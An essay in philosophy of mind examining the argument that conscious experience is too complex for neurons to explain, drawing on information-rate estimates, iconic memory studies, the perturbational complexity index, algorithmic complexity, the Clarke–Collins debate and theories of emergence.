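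The third kind of complexity is molecular. A neuron contains thousands of kinds of protein, builds and repairs its own membranes, burns fuel and switches genes on and off. In *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Parra (2025) lists many processes that the threshold unit leaves out, including changes in the cell's internal skeleton and the influence of electric fields. Parra also quotes the biologist Tecumseh Fitch, who argues from the abilities of single-celled organisms that threshold models "vastly underestimate the processing power of single neurons". A paramecium, for example, has no synapses but can swim, find food and avoid danger.

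Parra's list mixes well-established processes with speculative ones, such as quantum effects on consciousness. A process can also take place in a neuron without shaping its signals. A liver cell has molecular machinery comparable to a neuron's, but it has no dendrites and fires no spikes. Much of what a neuron's molecules do keeps the cell alive, whatever the cell is signalling. In a reply to Parra's post, Mitchell Porter argues that a more detailed simulation can include any of the extra processes that do affect signalling.

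Whether the first step of the complexity argument is obvious depends on the kind of complexity meant. Crick's remark that an individual neuron is "rather dumb" fits a threshold unit better than a pyramidal cell, but it has some truth, since even the most complicated cell in these studies can only fire or not fire in any given millisecond. Whether a cell's inputs alone could carry a whole experience is a separate question that matters mainly to the single-neuron theory. If complexity is measured by molecules, however, the first step is not obvious. A complete description of one neuron would have to specify billions of molecules, and anyone who says that an experience is more complex than that needs a way to measure the experience.

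## How complex a conscious experience is

Researchers have no agreed way to measure the complexity of an experience. They have measured how fast people use information, how much people pick up from a brief glimpse, and how varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. How an experience compares with a neuron depends on which of these measures one uses.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

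Their method starts from how uncertain an observer is about what a person will do next. If the possible actions a₁, a₂ and so on have probabilities p(a₁), p(a₂) and so on, the uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is:

H(A) = −Σ p(aᵢ) log₂ p(aᵢ)

This total grows as the observer measures the person's movements more finely. Zheng and Meister therefore consider only tasks with a clear standard of success, and subtract the variation that has nothing to do with the task:

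I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here C is the task and everything the person has done so far, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty about A that remains once C is known. When a typist copies a manuscript without mistakes, C determines the next key, so H(A|C) is zero and the rate depends only on how unpredictable the text is. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. An expert who types 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, types 10 characters a second, or about 10 bits a second.

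Finger speed does not explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. The holder of a recent record inspected his cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A shuffled pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a champion who memorised one in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second. The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's survey are 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

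Other estimates are also low. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an older figure of about 40 bits per second for conscious processing, and *The restless brain* puts conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less. By comparison, Zheng and Meister calculate that the cones (colour receptors) in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

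Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, and they accept that a rate would be hard even to define for dancing or dreaming. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate also omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would make the total vastly higher. But he called their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection therefore doesn't support the complexity argument, because the processing he wants to add is unconscious.

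A bigger problem with using the rate to measure experience is that it applies only to people performing a task. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), it measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. Someone lying on the grass watching clouds has no task, and so no rate, but is certainly having an experience.

Zheng and Meister estimate that a spike carries about 2 bits. On this measure, a cortical neuron that fires a few times a second transmits roughly 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person, and one cone transmits about 270 bits per second. These rates are not quite comparable with a person's, though. Experimenters measure a neuron's rate by repeating a stimulus many times and counting every difference in the response that reliably reflects the stimulus. For a person, Zheng and Meister count only the differences that matter to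 a task. A person's rate would probably be much higher if it were measured the way a neuron's is.

### How much a glimpse contains

Most people feel that they see far more at a glance than 10 bits per second would allow. Zheng and Meister call this feeling an illusion. Sharpness and colour fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, but people find detail wherever they look, so they assume they were seeing it all along. Zhaoping (2026), in *Vision as looking and seeing through a bottleneck*, likewise holds that people recognise only a tiny fraction of what reaches the retina. But researchers have long disputed whether people also experience things they do not recognise or cannot report.

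The dispute goes back to an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed 12 letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could usually name only about four, although many said they had seen more. In another version, Sperling played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters vanished to indicate which row to report. People could then name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they did not know the row in advance, about nine letters must have been available to them when the tone sounded. Psychologists call this store iconic memory, and it lasts a few hundred milliseconds. If each letter is one of 20 consonants, it carries just over 4 bits, so people could report about 17 bits and had about 39 available.

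The philosopher Ned Block used experiments like this to argue that experience "overflows" what people can think about and report. People say they saw all the letters, and their answers after the tone show that they had detailed information about most of them. But working memory, which keeps items in mind for use, can hold only about four. Block concluded that people experience the specific shapes of more letters than working memory can hold. He thought the best explanation for why people are convinced they saw all the letters is that they did see them all.

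The argument depends on what people experience before the tone. They may see a vague array of letter-like shapes, while the exact shapes remain in an unconscious store until the tone directs attention to one row. In *What Is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?*, Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher (2016) similarly proposed that people see a few attended things in detail and the rest as a summary, such as the average colour of a group of objects or the general character of a scene. This would explain why a scene seems full although people often miss large changes in it.

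Defenders of rich experience have answered both points. *An embarrassment of richnesses* argues that the evidence from missed changes is consistent with experience having all the content it seems to have. For example, someone could experience two pictures fully and still fail to compare them. The summaries are also more detailed than averages. In *Explicit access to detailed representations of feature distributions*, people who briefly saw a set of coloured objects could accurately report how common a particular colour was. To do that by sampling individual objects, they would have had to hold 20 to 35 of them in working memory. This is still a kind of summary, though, since a person can know how common green was without noticing where the green objects were.

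Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, tested whether people know what is in iconic memory as well as they know what is in working memory. They showed 101 people a ring of letters for a quarter of a second, then asked where a particular letter had been and how confident they were. Some questions came a quarter of a second after the letters vanished, when iconic memory could still help, and others came after 8 seconds. People could handle more letters after the short delay. But when the researchers adjusted the number of letters to make accuracy equal at both delays, people's confidence after the long delay was a better guide to whether they were right. The researchers take this as evidence against the rich view. It is evidence only if confidence reflects what people experience, and Block's defenders can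 reply that judging one's own accuracy requires the same access that experience is supposed to overflow.

Haun, Tononi and colleagues argue in *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?* that much of the apparent poverty of visual experience comes from how it is tested. When people choose between two buttons, each answer can convey at most 1 bit, however much they have seen. Haun and colleagues favour letting people freely describe what they saw, because the number of possible descriptions is enormous.

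Qianchen, Gallagher and Tsuchiya (2022), in *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance*, tried to get around the limit by asking many questions about each picture. They showed a photograph for 133 milliseconds, followed by scrambled images to cut processing short. They then showed about 20 small patches, one at a time, and asked whether each came from the photograph. People were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Twenty yes-or-no answers at 80 per cent accuracy convey fewer than 6 bits in total, so the case for richness relies, as Sperling's did, on people not knowing what they would be asked. But most of the patches came from unrelated photographs, and someone who had grasped only the general subject of the picture could have rejected many of those.

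The largest estimate comes from counting the information in pictures instead of in answers. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) starts from a high-definition video frame of about 50 million bits. Compression that most viewers do not notice reduces this to about 267,000 bits, and a further tenfold cut, assumed in order to allow for the limits of perception, leaves about 25,000. The method measures what a picture needs to contain to look right wherever someone looks, not what a person experiences in one glance. Experience may even lack details that any picture must have. For example, any drawn triangle must be equilateral, isosceles or scalene. Yetter-Chappell argues in *Low Res Consciousness* that there could be an experience of a triangle that is none of these, because it leaves the relative lengths of the sides open.

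### The brain's response to a magnetic pulse

None of these methods works for patients who cannot answer questions. After a severe brain injury, a person may be conscious but unable to understand speech or move. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, researchers bypass the senses and the muscles by stimulating the cortex directly. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil against the scalp delivers a brief magnetic pulse that makes the neurons beneath it fire. Electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response as an electroencephalogram (EEG). *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* reports that activity spreads from the stimulated spot to other regions in people who are awake, but stays local in non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep.

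The perturbational complexity index, which Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, turns this response into a single number. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes how researchers calculated it for one patient. They recorded the response from 62 electrodes for 300 milliseconds after the pulse and used a model to estimate where in the cortex the signals came from. They then used a statistical test to mark each place at each moment with a 1 if the pulse had caused significant activity there and a 0 if not, producing a grid of 1s and 0s.

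An algorithm then tests how far the grid can be compressed. The Lempel–Ziv method, a relative of the methods that computers use to shrink files, reads the digits in order and cuts them into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it forms a sequence that has not appeared before. A row of 16 zeros has only two pieces, the first zero and the rest, which repeats it. The sequence 0001101001000101 is the same length but has six pieces: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. The number of pieces, c, is a practical stand-in for algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an exact description of a thing.

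Bigger grids have more pieces, and so do grids with a more even mixture of 1s and 0s. The final step corrects for this by dividing c by roughly the number of pieces in a random grid of the same size and mixture. If L is the number of digits and p is the proportion of 1s, the index is:

PCI = c × log₂L ÷ (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A highly repetitive response has an index near 0, and one as irregular as chance has an index near 1.

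Casali and colleagues found index values between 0.44 and 0.67 in healthy people who were awake. According to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*, researchers generally treat values below 0.31 as a sign of unconsciousness, and the index separates waking from non-REM sleep, anaesthesia and coma. Anaesthesia is a useful test because people under ketamine may be unresponsive yet describe vivid dreams afterwards. Sarasso and colleagues reported in 2015 that the index stayed at waking levels under ketamine but fell under propofol and xenon, after which people reported no experience.

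In the original study, patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness, had values from 0.19 to 0.31. Patients in a minimally conscious state, who show faint or intermittent signs, had values from 0.32 to 0.49. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* describes a test of the method on 24 other patients. The index was in the conscious range for 11 of the 12 minimally conscious patients and below it for seven of the 11 unresponsive patients. The other four unresponsive patients had high values. They may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong, and their behaviour cannot show which. *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* mentions a larger group of 38 minimally conscious and 43 unresponsive patients, in which the index detected 94 per cent of the minimally conscious ones.

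These results make the index a good indicator of whether someone is conscious, but not a measure of how complex their experience is. The grid records how the cortex reacts to an artificial pulse. It contains nothing about what the person was seeing or thinking, so it could not distinguish a dream of a crowded market from a dream of an empty field. The index reflects the brain's capacity for complex activity, which can go partly unused. A higher value also does not mean a richer experience, since purely random activity would have the highest value.

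The link with complexity also doesn't show that every conscious process must be complicated. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) points out that a few interacting neurons could often carry out the essential mechanisms that scientific theories propose for consciousness, so either very small networks can be conscious or those theories have left something out.

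### The grain problem

Some experiences seem simpler than the brain activity behind them. In the 1960s, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars based an argument on this, using the example of a pink ice cube. Every region of the cube, however small, looks pink. But physics describes the cube as a collection of colourless particles with gaps between them. Sellars held that if a thing consists entirely of parts, its properties must consist in the properties and relations of those parts. Since no arrangement of colourless particles adds up to an unbroken expanse of pink, the pink cannot belong to the cube that physics describes.

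Placing the pink in the experience of the person looking at the cube doesn't remove the difficulty if that experience is brain activity, because the brain also consists of separate cells, which consist of particles. Philosophers call this the grain problem, because the experience seems smooth and the brain is grainy. Sellars expected that science would eventually need basic constituents other than particles to account for sensations.

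A common answer is that a brain can represent an area as uniform without containing anything uniform. A short computer program can specify a million identical pink dots without being pink or smooth itself. On this view, an experience without gaps is just one that registers no gaps. A defender of Sellars can reply that this explains why people judge the cube to be uniform, but not why it looks uniform to them. The disagreement is then about the explanatory gap, and the number of parts in the brain no longer matters much.

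The grain problem is a difficulty for anyone who accepts the complexity argument. If that objection succeeds, neurons can't explain the sight of pink because the experience is too simple for them, whereas the complexity argument requires it to be too complex. Someone could apply the two objections to different experiences, but not to the same experience in the same sense.

A uniform patch can seem simple or rich depending on the measure. Its algorithmic complexity looks low, because a short program can describe it. But Qianchen and colleagues point out that someone who sees a red patch can report its exact shade, shape, position and texture, and could deny having seen any of millions of film frames. If the information in an experience depends on how many alternatives it rules out, and all the alternatives are equally likely, seeing a plain red patch carries as much information as seeing a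 crowded street.

### Comparing an experience with a neuron

The first premise of the complexity argument is that an experience is more complex than any single neuron. Information rates don't support this premise, because a person performing a task and a cortical neuron both have rates of about 10 bits per second.

The premise is more plausible when it compares the content of a moment of experience with a neuron's output. In 300 milliseconds, roughly as long as iconic memory lasts, a neuron transmitting 10 bits per second sends about 3 bits. The four letters that Sperling's participants could name amount to about 17 bits. So the experience contains more than the neuron's output, whether or not Block is right about overflow.

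Sevush argues in *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness* that a single neuron receives enough information for a complete experience. He estimates that a human pyramidal cell has about 40,000 synapses and supposes that only a thousandth of them, or 40, take part in a given experience. If each is either active or inactive, they can form 2⁴⁰ patterns (about a trillion), or 40 bits. This is almost exactly the amount of information Sperling's participants had in iconic memory. Using all 40,000 synapses would allow 40,000 bits, more than the estimated 25,000 for a visual frame.

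These figures are upper limits on what could reach the cell, not measurements of what it can tell apart. However sensitive its dendrites are, a neuron can only fire or not fire, so a vast number of different input patterns have the same result. On this measure, Sevush's calculation counts against the premise only if an experience can consist of the signals arriving at a cell, whatever the cell then does with them, as the single-neuron theory proposes.

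The perturbational complexity index can't be used to compare the complexity of an experience with that of a neuron. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many cells, so the index has no value for one neuron. One could compress a record of a single neuron's spikes and compare the result with the index for a whole cortex, but neither number would describe an experience.

The remaining measure of complexity is the length of an exact description. For a neuron, with its billions of molecules, this is very long. For an experience, it depends on what an experience is. If an experience is the activity of a population of neurons, an exact description of it must describe that population, and would be longer than an equally detailed description of one member. The premise that an experience is more complex than any single neuron would then be true, but it would not count against the view that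 neurons alone explain the mind, because the extra complexity would belong to the neurons themselves.

If an experience is distinct from neural activity, we can describe only how it seems. Describing the sight of plain pink might take a single line, far less than describing a neuron. Nobody knows how to write such a description for the sight of a crowded street, so nobody can say whether it would be longer than the neuron's.

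## Whether parts can make up a whole more complex than themselves

The complexity argument also depends on its second premise, that nothing can explain something more complex than itself. One argument for this premise is that parts can only give a whole what they already have. Samuel Clarke and Anthony Collins debated that claim in a series of pamphlets in 1707 and 1708.

### Clarke against Collins

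Clarke was a clergyman who defended Newton's physics, and Collins was a freethinker and a friend of the philosopher John Locke, who had suggested that God could give the power of thought to suitably arranged matter. In 1706 the scholar Henry Dodwell argued from the Bible that the soul perishes at death unless God intervenes. Clarke replied that the soul cannot be material and so does not naturally perish, and Collins attacked Clarke's proof.

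*Clarke, Collins and Compounds* (Attfield, 1977) reconstructs Clarke's proof that matter cannot be conscious. Matter always has parts, and the qualities of anything with parts are the sum or result of similar qualities in those parts, as the height of a wall is the sum of the heights of its bricks and mortar. A conscious brain would therefore need conscious particles. But a person is not a collection of smaller conscious beings, so whatever is conscious has no parts and cannot be matter. Clarke asked his readers to imagine three hundred particles a mile apart, which clearly do not form one conscious being. Pushing them together leaves them just as distinct, so he did not see how any arrangement could make them one conscious being.

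Collins answered that a rose has the power to produce a sweet smell, although none of its particles has that power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003), Clarke replied by sorting qualities into three classes. Size and motion really belong to a thing, and a whole gets them from its parts. Smells, tastes and sounds are effects a thing produces in something else, so the sweetness is in the person who smells the rose. Magnetism and gravity are only names for the effects of certain motions. Clarke thought consciousness was a real quality of whatever has it, so it could not be a mere effect or name.

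In a passage that Barham and Keck reprint in *Does Matter Think?*, Collins objected that this was an argument from ignorance, since matter may have other kinds of power that people don't know of. Parts with different powers might also unite to produce a power that none of them has, as the parts of a clock do. His best example was the eye. Every piece of a divided body has size, however small the piece, but altering the smallest part of an eye can end the eye's power to contribute to sight. That power cannot be divided among the parts as size can. Clarke answered that this power was not a real quality, though he wavered on this.

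Collins then pointed out that a round body need not have round parts. He granted that a whole has only the same broad kinds of quality as its parts, such as shape and motion, but argued that it can have a particular shape or motion that no part has. He suggested that consciousness was a motion of this sort. Clarke replied that the arcs of a circle fit the same formula as the circle, whereas consciousness is nothing like motion.

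Scholars disagree about who won. The philosopher Marleen Rozemond argued in 2009 that Collins gave up the crucial point when he accepted that wholes and parts share the same broad kinds of quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that he conceded nothing. Attfield thinks Clarke had the stronger case given what both men assumed, but rejects his rule. We can explain how a horse runs without supposing that its nerves or muscles can run. Clarke also faced a problem because he seems to have believed that the soul takes up space. Collins replied that God could then divide it, so the soul would have parts too.

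Attfield also notes that Clarke's rule works only if we add how the parts fit together. The same arcs can form a circle or a wavy line. Once the arrangement counts, a whole can easily have properties that none of its parts has. Clarke can still object that consciousness differs in kind from size and motion and is too unified to belong to something with parts, but neither objection is about complexity. His rule even allows a whole to have more of a property than any of its parts, as a wall is taller than any of its bricks.

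### Three units that do what one cannot

Collins had no example whose workings both sides could follow completely. The threshold unit provides one, and four conditions are enough to prove that no single unit can compute XOR, which means firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ, each pattern of inputs sets a condition:

- Neither input is on, so the unit must stay quiet: 0 < θ
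- Only the first is on, so it must fire: w₁ ≥ θ
- Only the second is on, so it must fire: w₂ ≥ θ
- Both are on, so it must stay quiet: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Because θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

Three units can do it together. Two of them receive both inputs, each with a weight of 1. One has a threshold of 1 and fires when at least one input is on, while the other has a threshold of 2 and fires only when both are. The third unit receives their outputs, with a weight of 1 for the "at least one" unit and −1 for the "both" unit, and has a threshold of 1.

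| Inputs | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Total reaching the third unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | quiet |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fires |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fires |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | quiet |

The same method works for any rule that assigns a yes or no to each pattern of a fixed number of on-or-off inputs. Each pattern that should produce a yes gets its own unit, which responds to that pattern alone. The unit has a weight of 1 for every input that is on in the pattern and −1 for every input that is off, and its threshold is the number of inputs that are on in the pattern. Any other pattern leaves the total below the threshold. A final unit fires if any of these units does. The network may need a huge number of units, but each is as simple as before.

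The network computes a function that none of its units could compute alone, and the units and their connections fully explain how. This refutes the one-at-a-time version of the second premise, at least for functions. Some human dendrites may compute XOR by themselves, but that doesn't affect the result, because the proof is about threshold units.

Clarke could reply that the third unit's output is a spike, just like the outputs of the other two, so the network has no new kind of quality. That is right, and XOR does not show that a network could have experiences. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) treats XOR as a trivial example, noting that file cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack. But the second premise is supposed to hold for everything, so a trivial counterexample is enough to refute it.

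### A limit on how complex a whole can be

There is a true principle that resembles the second premise. If K stands for algorithmic complexity, then:

K(whole) ≤ K(parts, arrangement, inputs) + c

Here "whole" means a full record of what the system does, and "parts" includes the rules they follow. The inequality holds because a program can produce this record in two steps. It first describes the parts, their arrangement and everything that reaches them from outside, using the shortest program that does this, and then runs a general-purpose simulator to work out what happens next. The shortest program that produces the record can be no longer than this one. The constant c is the length of the simulator, which is the same for every system. If the parts behave partly at random, the random outcomes count as inputs.

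A whole can therefore be far more complex than any one of its parts, because no single part contains the arrangement. But it cannot be much more complex than the parts, arrangement and inputs together. This limit supports the second premise only if the premise is about neurons taken together, and the comparison must then be with a whole brain, including its wiring.

We can roughly estimate how much information the brain's wiring could contain. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion) bits, or about 36. The exact neuron count hardly matters, since 60 billion gives 35.8 bits and 100 billion gives 36.5. Listing the sources of a neuron's 7,000 input connections takes about 250,000 bits. If all 86 billion neurons had that many, the whole list would take about 22 quadrillion bits, or 2.7 million gigabytes. The true figure is lower because 7,000 is an average for the neocortex,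 and the cerebellum's granule cells have far fewer inputs. The neocortex's 150 trillion synapses alone would take about 5 quadrillion bits.

These figures are upper bounds on the complexity of the wiring. The order of a neuron's connections in the list does not matter, and leaving it out saves about 11 of the 36 bits for each connection. Many connections also come from nearby cells, and identifying one of 100,000 neighbours takes only 17 bits. Other regularities would shorten the list further, and there is no general method for finding the shortest possible description. However, the list includes only which cells connect, and omits the strength of each synapse, its place on the dendrite and everything else about the cells.

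The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it takes about 6 billion bits. The neocortical list is nearly a million times longer, so the genome cannot contain it item by item. The wiring may follow rules that a genome can encode briefly, which would explain part of the difference. By the inequality, any complexity beyond that of the genome must come from elsewhere, such as the rest of the fertilised egg, the person's surroundings and experiences, and chance events during growth.

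No published estimate of the content of an experience comes near the length of the wiring list. The 25,000-bit estimate for a glimpse is a tenth of the length of one neuron's list of connections. An uncompressed video frame of 50 million bits is about 100 million times shorter than the neocortical list. These comparisons do not prove that a brain is more complex than an experience, because the list is only an upper bound on the brain's complexity, but people who claim the opposite have no figures to support them.

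The inequality applies only to what a program could work out from the parts, and some philosophers deny that experience can be worked out this way.

### Weak and strong emergence

A property of a whole is weakly emergent if the parts lack it but it follows from the parts and their arrangement. It is strongly emergent if it does not follow even from complete knowledge of them. Chalmers adds that weakly emergent properties are unexpected, which would rule out XOR because it follows too obviously from its parts.

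The standard example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on a grid of squares that are either on or off, and each square has eight neighbours. At every step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other squares turn off or stay off.

If three squares in a row are on and everything else is off, the middle square has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end square has only one, so it turns off. The squares directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they turn on. The row becomes a column, which then becomes a row again by the same reasoning. A pattern of five squares, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps but one square further along a diagonal, so it appears to crawl across the grid. No square moves,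 and none of the rules is about gliders, but applying the rules to the starting pattern is enough to produce the glider.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He gives two reasons, neither of which is about complexity. First, a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not work out what it is like to see red. Second, it seems coherent to suppose a world physically identical to ours but without any experience. If these claims are right, facts about experience do not follow from physical facts. Whether they are right is the problem of the explanatory gap.

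On Chalmers's view, a person's brain state determines what the person experiences, but only because basic laws of nature link the two. Neural activity would then be enough to produce experience in the actual world, but the neurons-alone view would be false, because a full explanation would also need those laws. Chalmers compares his view with that of the British philosopher C. D. Broad, who in the 1920s also proposed special laws linking different levels of nature.

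### Kim's objection

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that strongly emergent properties would have nothing to do. Suppose pain is strongly emergent, and that a pain makes someone afraid. The pain emerges from a neural state, which can be called P, and the fear emerges from another neural state, Q. In Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emergentists accept that a neural state guarantees whatever emerges from it. The fear will therefore occur if Q does, so the pain can cause the fear only by causing Q. Similarly, people relieve a pain by changing the neural state behind it, which is why they take ibuprofen.
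2. P guarantees the pain, and the pain is supposed to be enough to bring about Q.
3. So P is enough to bring about Q, and the pain is redundant.

If P and the pain both caused Q, then every effect of every experience would have two sufficient causes, like a window that two stones hit at the same instant, each hard enough to break it. It would be a strange coincidence for this to happen every time. It also wouldn't satisfy emergentists, who want experiences to contribute something new.

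In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) accepted that wholes can have effects that their parts cannot. In his example, a one-kilogram vase dropped from a window has effects that none of its molecules could have, because none of them weighs a kilogram. But the vase's weight follows from its parts, so it does not compete with them as a cause. Kim objected to the idea of a property that depends wholly on its base, cannot be reduced to it and still has causal powers of its own.

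Strong emergentists can answer that P is enough to bring about Q only because it also brings about the pain, and that the laws governing neurons and particles would not have produced Q by themselves. On this view the pain does contribute to Q, but the view also implies that cells in a conscious brain sometimes behave in ways that ordinary physics does not predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* notes that the equations of physics leave room for additional forces, but it also quotes the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, who wrote in 1992 that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for them.

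Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, proposes that the parts have latent powers that take effect only in certain combinations. Emergent properties could then affect later events at lower levels. But a complete description of the parts would include their latent powers, so whatever emerged would seem to follow from the parts, which would make the emergence weak.

Another option is to accept that experiences have no effects. This is consistent with physics, but it has the odd result that pain never causes anyone to say they are in pain.

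Kim explains how pain can have effects by reducing it to a neural state. Suppose that "pain" just means whatever state tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes people to recoil. If neuroscientists find that a certain neural state fills this role in humans, then a person in that state is in pain, and no special law is needed to link the two. The pain has all the effects of the neural state and does not compete with it. But Kim doubted that anyone could define the felt quality of pain in this way. His objection therefore does not prove that neurons alone explain the mind, but it does force defenders of strong emergence to accept either experiences that have no effects or influences on neurons that nobody has detected.

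### Scheffel's argument from computation

Chalmers based his case for strong emergence on the nature of experience. The plasma physicist Scheffel, in *On the Solvability of the Mind-Body Problem*, reaches the same conclusion from complexity alone. If he is right, the brain is too complex for consciousness to be reduced to neurons.

He starts from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's idea that a theory must be simpler than what it explains. If an experiment yields ten points on a graph, some formula with ten adjustable numbers will always fit them all, so finding one explains nothing. If a formula with only three adjustable numbers fits all ten points, it has captured a real pattern.

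This requirement is compatible with the complexity argument's second premise, that an explanation must be at least as complex as what it explains, although it sounds like the reverse. By the inequality above, a theory and its starting conditions together cannot be simpler than the shortest description of the data. But they can be much shorter than a full list of the data, which is what makes a theory useful.

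Scheffel's main example is the logistic map, a rule for producing a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1:

xₙ₊₁ = λxₙ(1 − xₙ)

Starting from x₀, the rule gives x₁, then x₂ and so on. For most values of λ there is no compact formula that goes straight from x₀ to xₙ, and when λ is slightly below 4 the numbers look random. A simpler rule, xₙ₊₁ = A + λxₙ, does have a shortcut. When λ is not 1, it is:

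xₙ = x₀λⁿ + A(1 − λⁿ) ÷ (1 − λ)

Scheffel imagines robots whose joints move according to logistic maps. Their designers fail to make them jump, but some later learn to do it by themselves. Because the map has no shortcut formula, he concludes that no theory can explain the jumping. Neurons also respond in nonlinear ways and affect one another step after step, so he draws the same conclusion about consciousness.

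The logistic map does not support this. The rule, a value for λ and a ten-digit starting number fit on one line, and they generate as many numbers as anyone wants. By Chaitin's standard, this is an excellent theory of the sequence. Scheffel excludes it only by adding a further requirement, that a reduction must provide an explicit solution. A shortcut also makes less difference than he suggests. When λ is exactly 4, the logistic map has one:

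xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

The sequence is just as erratic as before, and a tiny error in x₀ still roughly doubles at each step. It would be strange to say that the numbers reduce to the rule when λ is 4 but are something more than the rule when λ is 3.99.

Scheffel also argues for the stronger claim that the reduction is impossible even in principle. Physicists have estimated that the observable universe can store about 10¹²⁰ bits. If someone writes out xₙ entirely in terms of x₀, the number of times x₀ appears doubles at every step. After about 396 steps, the formula would not fit in the universe. For a neuron, Scheffel assumes that it connects to 7,000 cells, that its response to their combined signal is cubic, and that an experience may require half a second of brain activity. With a new state every 18 milliseconds, the formula passes the limit within that time, after 27 steps. He concludes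 that nature itself has no way to relate conscious states to the activity of neurons.

But a written-out formula can be far longer than the algorithmic complexity of what it describes, because the formula repeats the same expressions while a program can calculate each result once and reuse it. Similarly, the number 2⁴⁰⁰ written as a row of strokes would not fit in the universe, yet anyone can reach it by doubling 1 four hundred times. To find the first ten digits of x₄₀₀, a computer has to start with about 130 digits and apply the rule 400 times, which takes a fraction of a second. Scheffel's neuron model is also manageable. With his figure of a billion neurons for consciousness, 27 steps require about 190 trillion additions, a number with 15 digits rather than 120.

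Scheffel's example from biology has a similar problem. Myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, is a chain of 153 amino acids. With 20 kinds of amino acid, about 10¹⁹⁹ such chains are possible, and he concludes that myoglobin's ability to bind oxygen cannot be reduced to its components. But that is the number of possible chains, and specifying myoglobin's actual sequence takes about 660 bits. By the same reasoning, the order of the cards in two separately shuffled packs would be irreducible, since the packs have about 10¹³⁶ possible orders between them. Finding a useful protein by trying every chain would be hopeless, but explaining how an existing one works does not require that search.

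Scheffel anticipates part of this reply, saying that a simulation as detailed as the original is a copy, not an explanation, and that people can build things they do not understand. This is a reasonable point about understanding, since someone could run a perfect simulation of a brain and learn very little from it. But the lack of a shortcut only means that people have to go through the steps to find out what happens, as they do in the Game of Life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mark Bedau uses this feature to define weak emergence. He calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale facts but can be derived from them only step by step.

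Scheffel's calculation would also apply to neurons that process information unconsciously. If it worked, it would show that most of what brains do is irreducible, as are the weather and much of chemistry. Scheffel accepts some of this, saying that his conclusion about consciousness also holds for the subconscious. But this means his argument does not identify anything special about experience that neurons fail to explain.

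### When the whole is simpler to model than its parts

Scheffel assumes that an explanation of consciousness would have to keep track of individual neurons. But a description that covers only what the whole does can sometimes be much shorter. For example, the position of a clock's hands is easy to predict, although an exact description of the atoms in just one of its cogs would be extremely long.

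The economist Robin Hanson applied this thought to the brain in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* on Overcoming Bias. He compared two ways to build a machine that does what a brain does. Engineers could find a substitute for the whole brain, or for each cell, and then connect the substitute cells as in a real brain. Hanson says a brain cannot be simpler than its cells, but the best working model of a brain might be simpler than the best working model of a cell. This would happen if what the brain does is basically simple and evolution found a complicated way of doing it.

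Algorithmic complexity supports Hanson's distinction. An exact description of a brain, plus about 36 bits to identify one cell, is enough to produce an exact description of that cell. The cell can therefore be more complex than the brain by at most about 36 bits plus a constant. This limit doesn't apply to models of what the cell and the brain do, because a model can leave out details that don't affect the task.

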